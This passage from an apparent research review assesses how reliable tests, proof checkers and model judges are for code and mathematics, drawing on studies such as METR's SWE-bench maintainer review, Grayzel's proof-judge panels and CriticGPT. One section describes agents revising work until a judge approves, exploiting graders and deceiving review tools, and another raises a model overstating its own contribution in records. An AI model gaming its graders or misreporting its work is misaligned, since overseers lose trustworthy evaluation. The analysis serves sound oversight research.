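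The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is more convincing on both counts. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests that five models had produced for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems. Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without being told which patches were written by people.

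The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their judgement was unreliable too. METR allowed for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

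The adjustment is rough because it rests on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. The comparison with people is also unequal, because the human developers could usually revise their work after feedback, while the models had one attempt. All five models are at least a year old, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

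The maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's coding standards. A team could automate part of this review with formatting and type-checking tools, which the maintainers did not have during the study, but it is much harder to write a program that detects needlessly complicated code. The maintainers rejected other patches because they broke other code or did not fix the original problem, which the tests should have caught.

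The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those problems. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. On the more ordinary problems in METR's sample, the tests were a good basis for rejecting patches but a much weaker one for accepting them.

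### Proofs with and without Lean

OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026, which allow a comparison between results that a program has checked and results that it hasn't. An unreleased model produced the results after receiving about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean.

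Without a Lean proof, a reader has to check the whole argument. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that one contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and that the other two depended on the result. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. A reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation, but Lean would normally reject the next step because it would no longer follow.

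Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors found in the first day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, which would have given readers a smaller, safer set to start with.

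A Lean proof removes most of the work of checking that a theorem is true, but readers still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. They also can't assume the accompanying paper is correct. A month before the large release, OpenAI had published a solution, with a Lean proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper.

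Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem holds, but nobody has formally checked the argument in the paper. This matters to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's method on another problem.

Lean also cannot determine who had an idea first. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with formal proofs. Scientific American reported that, according to experts who read the paper, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. The proofs could still be valid, but the experts' complaint contradicted the company's claim that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

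Human readers also have to decide which correct results are worth their time. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that he found only seven relevant, and that only one had been formally verified. More Lean proofs would settle whether the other results are true but would not make them relevant. Some manuscripts were very hard to read, and a proof that nobody understands is of limited use to other mathematicians even if it is correct.

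These benefits depend on outsiders having access to the proof. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until someone publishes it, other mathematicians cannot read it or run a proof checker on it, and must rely on the judgement of OpenAI and the committee.

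### What a check can decide alone

A proof checker can establish whether a theorem is true once experts have agreed on its formal statement and the assumptions it may use. Experts may still want to read the proof to understand it, but requiring them to do so would add little to the verdict. Checking the statement instead of the proof can save them a great deal of time, because even a theorem with a very long proof may have a short statement. They also need to check the definitions the statement relies on, but they can reuse the ones they have already accepted.

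Ordinary tests deserve less authority than proof checkers. A team can automatically block a patch that fails a test, provided that the author can ask a person to look at the test. It usually shouldn't approve a patch just because it passes, since the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Someone still has to look for untested behaviour and decide whether the code will be easy to maintain. A model may do some of this, but its judgement is only an opinion unless it is backed by a check that others can run. A team can accept work on tests alone when the task is small and the tests cover everything the team cares about, such as converting a file from one format to another and back without losing data.

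Replacing judgement with checks leaves some of the judgement to whoever writes the checks. If the same model writes a patch and its tests, both may contain the same error about what the task requires, and the patch will pass. The same can happen when a model translates a theorem into Lean and proves it. An expert should therefore read the formal statement, or decide what the tests must cover, even if nobody reads every line of the proof or patch.

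## How reliable model judges are on hard technical work

In published tests, the accuracy of model judges varies a great deal with the kind of work and with the material the judge receives alongside it. A company that lets a model approve code has to believe that the model rarely passes defective changes, and a journal that insists on human reviewers often believes the opposite, but the tests don't support either view in general.

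### The 85% figure from 2023

Model judges became popular largely because of one result in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers from six chatbots to 80 two-part questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% by chance.

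Only 20 of the 80 questions concerned mathematics or coding. The rest covered subjects such as writing and role-play, where a reader can often see which answer is more helpful without working anything out. The chatbots also varied widely in quality. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two chatbots were closely matched, and nearly always when they differed greatly in quality. Technical reviewers mostly have to compare closely matched work, because a correct proof and a proof with one wrong step can look almost identical.

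Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials, including at least one where it could solve the problem by itself. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem before judging, and to 3 when it first solved the problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference. This is a tiny test of an old model, but later work has confirmed that a reference solution helps a lot.

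Model judges also agreed less often with people who were specialists. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare answers to questions from their own fields. Model judges agreed with the dietitians' overall preferences 68% of the time and with the psychologists' 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

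### Code

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi et al., 2025) reviews 42 studies of model judges in software engineering, 27 of them on generated code. The judges did well when they had to understand what code means. In one study of programs translated between languages, their scores correlated with human scores at 0.81, compared with 0.34 for the best older metric. In another, GPT-4o matched or beat people at choosing accurate titles and summaries for bug reports, partly because the people got tired.

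Model judges did much worse at deciding whether code works. One large study found that GPT-4-turbo often misjudged correctness. In another, a judge asked to tell correct Python solutions from incorrect ones agreed with the known answers less than 42% of the time. Guessing between two solutions would be right 50% of the time, so the judge was either misled by appearances or often failed to choose. Once it could run the code, agreement rose to about 72%, but more than a quarter of its verdicts were still wrong on a question that good tests could settle.

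METR's study of maintainers showed that experts disagree about code too, but whether a patch is ready to merge is partly a matter of taste. On the narrower question of whether a change fixes a static analysis warning, Ahmed and colleagues' human raters agreed closely with each other. The models hardly agreed with the humans on that question, so disagreement among experts can't explain the models' worst result.

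An unreliable judge can still be useful for choosing between attempts. The review describes a judge that ranked ten programs by CodeGen-16B, an early coding model, for each problem in a set. Taking the top-ranked program raised the share of correct solutions from 21.2% to 31.1%. That is a good improvement for a step that takes little compute, but more than two-thirds of the chosen programs were still wrong.

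Most of the models in these studies are now old, and newer judges can usually run code and inspect a whole project. They may still have trouble noticing what is missing. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, agents that could run the tests were more likely than human engineers to overlook tests that were too weak.

### Informal proofs

The best evidence concerns informal proofs, written in ordinary mathematical language that proof-checking software can't read. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to build an automatic grader for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The grader receives the problem, the proof, a reference solution and marking guidelines, and awards up to 7 points.

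Luong and colleagues compared the grader with experts on 840 proofs by 14 models. The models' average scores from the grader correlated with those from the experts at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. For 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation on the harder problems was 0.87. These correlations are high, but they compare averages over 30 problems, where many of the grader's mistakes cancel out.

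Single proofs are harder to grade. In a second test, judges sorted 1,000 proofs into four categories, from correct to incorrect, without a reference solution or guidelines. The best model, OpenAI's o3, chose the same category as the human grader 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Luong and colleagues found that their own grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down correct but unconventional proofs. They recommend using it alongside human checking when an individual proof's grade matters.

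Newer judges do better on proofs from the same set of 1,000 when they have a reference solution and only need to decide between pass and fail. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested several on a random sample of 200. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human decision on 85.5% of proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that costs about a hundredth as much as Opus, on 87.5%. The sample is too small to rank these three. A program that marked every proof as a fail would have agreed with the human decision on 71.5%. Opus's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68.

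Grayzel also ran three cheap judges on the full set of proofs, of which people had passed 341 and failed 659. The counts below follow from the precision and recall in the paper.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Bad proofs passed (of 659) | Good proofs failed (of 341) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 120 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 63 | 64 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 183 | 16 |
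| Majority of the three | 86.3% | 107 | 30 |
| Pass only if all three pass | 87.9% | 45 | 76 |

The agreement rates differ by at most eight points, but the number of bad proofs passed varies by a factor of four. Even under the strictest rule, people had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed.

Human experts also disagree when they grade proofs. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to six American olympiad problems, and two experts graded the 48 resulting solutions. The experts gave the same mark out of 7 on 58% of them and were within one point on 85%. Their weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.76, and none of the 20 models matched it. Ospanov and colleagues also cite an agreement rate of about 90.4% between human graders in competitions that mark solutions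 only right or wrong. Grayzel's judges come fairly close to that rate, although the proofs were different.

The gap is wider for some judges on university mathematics. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues had 48 experts spend over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 proofs by five models. Seven model judges graded the same proofs, and several were much too generous. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%, so it must have passed at least about 70% of the proofs that the experts failed. Claude Opus 4.5 was less lenient, but still inflated scores by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

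*GTBench* (2026) tests models on graph theory. On its graduate-level proofs, agreement between individual experts and a model judge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 (kappa). The judge and the experts gave almost the same accuracy only for GPT-5 (82% and 81%). On one topic, the experts most often found invented claims in the proofs, while the judge most often found a wrong choice of algorithm, so an author who relied on the judge's explanation would have tried to fix the wrong problem.

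Human experts are a less certain standard on research mathematics. In *IMProofBench* (2025), two human graders gave a proof the same score on a scale of 0 to 3 in 56.2% of comparisons. They agreed 93.7% of the time about whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time about whether the logic was faulty. Sometimes the second grader rejected a proof because they did not know that a theorem it cited existed. A model judge that disagrees with such a grader may well be right, but a test that uses only one expert can't show this.

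### Replications and professional work

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics divide the work into 8,316 small requirements, and a model judge decides whether the agent has met each one. A judge based on o3-mini achieved an F1 score of 0.83 against human grades. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

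A judge that scores 0.83 isn't reliable enough to settle whether a single important requirement was met, though random errors matter less for a paper's final score, which combines about 400 requirements. The 0.83 is also calculated as if the human grades were correct, and it doesn't show how well a second expert would have done.

*GDPval* (2025), also from OpenAI, does make that comparison. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations, including legal briefs and engineering designs. An automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader could therefore replace one expert almost as well as another expert could, but either would be an unreliable basis for accepting or rejecting one engineer's design.

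### Evidence the judge never sees

A model judge can't detect a conflict between a response and source material it hasn't seen. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply approved it in three runs because it was fluent and suitably cautious. When the judge also saw the passages, it detected that one of them gave a price range.

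Kumar and colleagues tested three model judges, with and without the source, on claims that people had already checked against sources. Without the source, the judges had a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but using it made far less difference than providing the source. A team that sends its judge only the changed lines of a patch may therefore gain more by adding the surrounding code than by paying for a better model.

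A judge doesn't need the full source to check a piece of work. In one test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with all of it. Extra material can even make judgments less accurate. When the judge of a news summary received a correct reference summary along with the article, it lost 82% of the precision that the article had added, apparently because it treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. Luong and colleagues' grader may have marked down unconventional proofs for the same reason. A reference helps most when there is only one right answer.

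These experiments used mostly ordinary text, and Kumar and colleagues work for a company in the field. They made numerical predictions before running the tests and report that only 32 of the 81 they tested came true, which makes the theory behind the work doubtful. However, the gain from showing the source is large and appeared with all three judges.

### Favour for similar text and famous authors

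Models may prefer their own writing. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and that an early version of Claude favoured its own by 25%, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They considered the evidence inconclusive. Better evidence is hard to get because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

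In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) show that a simple comparison of review scores can give the misleading impression that language models favor papers written with a model's help. They studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences and used word frequencies to estimate which texts a model had helped to write. At one conference, model-assisted reviews scored papers written without a model's help about 0.25 points higher than other reviews did. For model-assisted papers, the difference was 0.63 points.

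Reviews written with a model's help no longer showed extra favour to papers written with a model's help once Sharma and colleagues controlled for paper quality. The assisted reviews were more lenient towards all weak papers, and the assisted papers were more often weak. Reviews written entirely by a model were worse, because they gave similar scores to nearly all papers and hardly separated good ones from bad. This is a more serious fault in a final judge than a slight preference for machine-written prose.

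The study doesn't rule out self-preference in general, since the researchers could not tell whether the same model had worked on both the paper and its review. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to self-preference in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. If that also holds for patches, a company that uses one model to write code and a closely related model to review it should expect some undeserved approvals.

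Authors' names can also sway model judges. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) changed the authors' affiliation, reputation and gender on economics papers and had a language model evaluate 9,030 versions. The model could tell strong papers from weak ones, but it favoured papers attributed to prominent institutions, famous economists and men. Human reviewers have similar biases. Removing the names is the obvious remedy for both, but it won't help when the text reveals who wrote it.

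### Errors that judges share

A team that doesn't trust one judge may use several and take a majority vote. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10.4% of cases, and with nine such judges this falls to 2.0%. But if half of each judge's errors are on cases that every judge gets wrong, and the rest are independent, the majority of three is wrong on 13.1% of cases and the majority of nine on 10.1%. Adding more judges like these can't bring the error rate below 10%.

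When language models are wrong, they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on questions with four options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share errors, as did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

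Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, using a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so plain agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Their measure removes this expected agreement, much as kappa does. More capable models make fewer errors, but a second such model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

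The most recent study, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), compared language models that score work against a rubric with two cheap classifiers that only return a probability for each permitted answer. On the cases where one classifier, Jev, was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected such different designs to fail on different cases.

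Escalating cases from one model to another therefore helped little. When Rao and Callison-Burch passed the classifiers' least confident cases to a language model, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points above the best single judge, even with the best possible thresholds. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors. Some of these errors may instead reflect faulty human labels or a different interpretation of the scale. Most of the material was essays and chatbot replies, so the exact figures may not apply to code.

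Grayzel's three proof judges also tended to pass the same bad proofs. Individually, they passed 9.6%, 18.2% and 27.8% of the 659 bad proofs. If their errors had been independent, all three would have passed only about 3 of the same proofs, but all three passed 45. Borderline proofs probably account for some of these, because the judges could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they could not give a nearly correct proof the 4 or 5 it deserved.

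Requiring all three judges on the panel to pass a proof reduced the number of bad proofs passed to 45, from 63 for the best single judge, and gave steadier results when Grayzel repeated the test. Majority voting was no better than the best single judge. Requiring unanimity is therefore a reasonable way to make a check stricter, but the three approvals are much weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

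### Work produced to please the judge

All the error rates given so far come from work whose authors were not trying to get past the judge being tested. Many authors now try to get past model judges, and an AI agent that revises a patch until a reviewer approves it is in effect doing the same.

Suppose a judge passes 10% of bad patches, and an agent that can't solve the problem keeps submitting new ones. If the verdicts are independent, the agent has a 65% chance of getting a bad patch approved within ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Verdicts on similar patches are not independent, so the true figure could be lower. But the agent may raise its chances by adapting to the judge's comments.

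Feedback from a poorly informed judge can also make honest work worse. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers to requests that came with constraints. The first drafts met 84% of the constraints. This fell to 70% after the model revised them using comments from a judge that had seen neither the request nor its constraints, and further rounds lowered it more. The model reached 87% when it was only told to revise, and 90% when it was given an exact list of the constraints it had failed. In another test, comments from a judge that saw the request but not the constraints did almost as much damage. A model reviewing code could easily be in the same position if it doesn't know the project's rules.

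One way to detect work that has been fitted to a model judge is to compare the judge's scores with experts' scores. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a system that improves its own olympiad proofs, and suggests treating any gap between automatic and human grades as a possible sign of such fitting. Mathematicians and former medallists graded one full run for each of two Gemini models without knowing the automatic scores, and their grades were close to the automatic ones. This shows that repeated revision doesn't always lead a model to exploit its grader, though human graders were needed to establish it.

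Some authors will deliberately deceive a judge. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026), in Science News, reports on this problem in tools for checking research, and Sharma and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which researchers manipulated reviews written by models. A judge's accuracy on ordinary submissions is a poor guide to how well it resists deception, because those submissions contain few attempts at it. The risk is also greater when a model is the final judge than when it is an aid.

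### Developers who rate their own progress

AI companies increasingly use their own models to evaluate those models. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude leads, under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

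A fixed bias in the rater could not explain most of this rise. If the rater had wrongly credited Claude with 5% of the work that people led, the February figure would have been about 5% or more. It was under 1%, so a constant error rate can account for at most about one point of the 26. The rest of the increase is either real or due to something that changed between February and August. For example, a newer rater model might credit Claude more readily, or Claude might now write more of the records that the rater reads and overstate its own part in the work.

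Outsiders could test this by rating a random sample of the work from both months without seeing the model's ratings. They would also need to agree on what leading a project means, since two experienced researchers could easily disagree about who led the work when a person chose the question and Claude did nearly everything else.

Self-rating is more worrying when a company has a commercial interest in the result, such as when it compares its models with those of its competitors. Google's grader for IMO-ProofBench is a Gemini model, and a Gemini system ranked first on the benchmark. Luong and colleagues based all their main results on human grades and published 1,000 of them, so others can check a grader against them. The human experts were still working for Google's study, but the ranking can't have come from a Gemini grader's bias toward Gemini answers.

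### Results that would justify letting a judge decide

A good test would use new pieces of work like those the judge will evaluate, and give the judge the same supporting material it will have in practice. At least two experts would examine each piece independently, and a third would settle disagreements, as Gonzalez and colleagues arranged where they could. The test would compare the judge's errors with those of a single working reviewer on the same cases.

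The test also needs enough defective artefacts. To be 95% confident that a judge misses no more than 5% of them, a team needs at least 59, and the judge must catch every one. If a tenth of a team's code changes are defective, experts would have to examine about 590 changes to find 59. Planting faults takes less work, but experts may not think that all the planted faults matter, as the AAAI-26 benchmark showed.

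A judge that passes should get a second test on work that an agent has revised in response to its comments. Experts would examine the approved versions, and the share of bad ones should be no higher than before. The team should also break down the results by who produced the work, because a low average could hide a high error rate on patches from a model that misses the same errors as the judge. It should repeat both tests when it changes the judge or when a new model starts writing the code.

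Model judges already come close to meeting the first of these standards on one narrow task. Luong and colleagues also built a judge that decides whether the final answer to an olympiad problem matches a known correct answer, even if the two are written differently. It rejected 8 of 525 right answers and accepted 1 of 275 wrong ones, so its true false-acceptance rate is probably below 2%. On full proofs, the strictest of Grayzel's panels accepted 45 of 659 bad ones (6.8%), even with a reference solution for comparison.

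## What an expert adds once the model has given its view

Even the strictest of Grayzel's panels of model judges passed 7% of bad proofs. An expert who can overrule the model will correct some of these mistakes but will also overrule some correct verdicts, so adding an expert can make the decisions worse.

### Corrections and wrong overrides

Suppose a model gives the right verdict on 90 of 100 code changes. An expert sees each verdict, examines the change and decides. The expert corrects 5 of the model's 10 mistakes but wrongly overrides 9 of its 90 correct verdicts.

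| | Expert keeps the verdict | Expert overrides it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Model wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Together, the expert and the model are right on 81 + 5 = 86 changes, four fewer than the model alone. The expert catches half of the model's mistakes but still lowers the overall accuracy of the decisions.

Let a be the share of cases the model gets right, r the share of its mistakes that the expert corrects, and w the share of its correct verdicts that the expert wrongly overrides. The pair's accuracy is

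a − w × a + r × (1 − a)

This is higher than a only when

r × (1 − a) > w × a

In other words, corrections must outnumber wrong overrides. When only two verdicts are possible, more than half of the expert's overrides must be right. In the example, only 5 of 14 were.

The more accurate the model, the fewer of its correct verdicts an expert can override before doing more harm than good. If the model is right 70% of the time, an expert who corrects half of its mistakes can override up to 21% of its correct verdicts without lowering overall accuracy. The limit falls to 5.6% when the model is 90% accurate and to 0.5% when it is 99% accurate. An expert who improved on last year's model may therefore make a better model's results worse this year, even if they are just as careful.

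A person and a model are complementary when they decide better together than either does alone. Suppose an expert scores 80 alone, the model scores 90 alone, and the expert scores 86 with the model's advice. The pair beats the expert but not the model, so it is not complementary. A study that compared the pair only with the unaided expert would still report a success.

Counting cases gives every mistake the same weight. In the earlier example, a missed defect cost $2,000, a wrongly rejected change $200 and each review $60. If the five corrections were all defects that the model had approved, they save $10,000. If the nine wrong overrides were all rejections of sound changes, they waste $1,800. After paying $6,000 for 100 reviews, the team is $2,200 better off than with the model alone, even though the expert and model together are less accurate. If the expert instead approved nine defects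 that the model had caught, those overrides would cost $18,000.

### What experiments have found on average

The best-known estimate comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

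People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combining them helped when people were better than the AI (0.46) and hurt when the AI was better (−0.54). Combinations also did worse on tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27), as they do when accepting or rejecting a patch, than on tasks where they created something (0.19, not significantly different from zero).

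In one set of experiments in the review, the AI was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they overrode its correct answers more often than they corrected its mistakes, by 4 cases in every 100. On birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes it made in every 100 cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

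That is a plausible explanation, but these experiments covered many kinds of tasks and participants, and most of the AI systems were not language models. The comparison with the better performer is also slightly too strict. Both scores are measured with some error, so choosing the higher one afterwards tends to select a score that is inflated by chance.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The results were similar to before. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 comparisons included the AI working alone, so most researchers could measure whether AI helped people but could not tell whether people helped the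 AI.

Results were better on both counts when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This gives some support to having a model check equations while an editor judges importance. But Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the others in other ways.

AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had an agent from another model family check more. So for most of the papers, a model made the final judgment about whether to include the study and what it had found. Reassuringly, the new averages resemble those of 2024, which came from almost entirely different studies.

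Experiments on people who check technical work are scarcer. The reproduction study by Brodeur and colleagues comes close, but it doesn't fit the 2024 pattern. Teams without AI did far better than AI-led teams, so combining people with AI should have helped, yet AI-assisted teams did no better than unaided ones. However, the unaided teams already succeeded 94% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The tests of proof grading described earlier compared models' marks with experts' marks, so they don't show how experts would grade a proof if they could see the model's mark.

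### Model critiques of code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) made the three-way comparison for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write comments on faults in short programs, mostly in Python. Contractors created training and test cases by inserting subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. To make sure the bugs were hard to find, the contractors checked that a model critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. A second set of programs contained natural bugs that a person had already noticed.

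Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed programs with or without help. They spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. Those with help started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. Raters then compared the reviews without knowing who had written them. The table ranks the results for the natural bugs.

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | False alarms and trivial complaints |
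|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | About the same as the pair | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | In between |

CriticGPT alone caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did alone. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and sometimes because they did not know the programming library involved.

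Contractors who had CriticGPT's help often deleted its comments but seldom added their own. They seem to have removed false alarms without finding many further bugs. CriticGPT could be set to write longer or shorter reviews, and longer ones caught more bugs but raised more false alarms. The contractors still complemented the model, because for a given number of false alarms, contractors and CriticGPT together covered more of the serious problems than CriticGPT alone did at any setting.

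Whether a team should use such a filter depends on how much harm false alarms do. If a false alarm only makes a coding agent run another test, the filter is hardly worth 50 minutes of an expert's time. It is worth much more when each false alarm sends a sound patch back to a volunteer who may abandon it.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that one rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. A second rater who saw such answers without a critique gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Some of the difference probably comes from real faults that the first rater missed. But the 24% covers only the answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and some contractors may have accepted an incorrect critique.

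The programs in the study were short, but real faults often involve several files. The contractors also wrote reviews but did not decide whether to accept the code, so the study can't show whether those decisions would have been better.

Developers have since come to receive a model's comments routinely, as in Copilot's default review. The pattern of errors recurred in the AAAI-26 survey by Biswas and colleagues, where respondents thought the model found more technical errors than people did but made more of its own. Stronger models leave people less to add. In the test on clinical-trial papers, the best model found 96% of the planted errors, so a reviewer could have added four percentage points at most. But planted errors are visible in the text, and an expert who knows how a system behaves in use may notice faults that nobody could see in the code alone.

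### Feedback on reviews at ICLR 2025

Conferences have run the largest randomised experiments on advice to technical reviewers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, describe one at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were selected to receive comments from a tool built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The tool posted its comments an hour after the reviewer submitted the review. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see them, and the reviewer could ignore them.

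The tool gave reviewers comments that suggested making vague criticisms specific, rephrasing unprofessional remarks, or reading passages that might answer their questions. Two copies of the model drafted the comments, and further steps merged them, removed wrong or petty ones, and put the rest into a standard format. The tool had no access to the reviewers' scores, and its designers did not want it to suggest new faults in the paper.

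Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. They adopted about 12,200 of the tool's nearly 70,000 suggestions. Being selected for comments made a review only 14 words longer on average, because most reviewers changed nothing. Two AI researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the updated review in 89 of 100 pairs, but all the pairs came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, the cases where the tool did best.

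The comments did not significantly change the average scores. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true effect could be anything from roughly zero to an increase of about three percentage points.

Thakkar and colleagues have good evidence that some reviewers will use a model's advice to write more clearly. Their experiment provides less evidence about whether a model can improve verdicts, because the tool did not assess whether a paper was good.

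### Permission to use a model at ICML 2026

In early 2026 another conference, ICML, tested what happens when reviewers may use a model of their own. Its conservative policy banned any use of language models in reviewing. Its permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand a paper, explore related work and polish the text of a review. They could not ask it about the paper's strengths and weaknesses, or have it suggest points for the review or questions for the authors.

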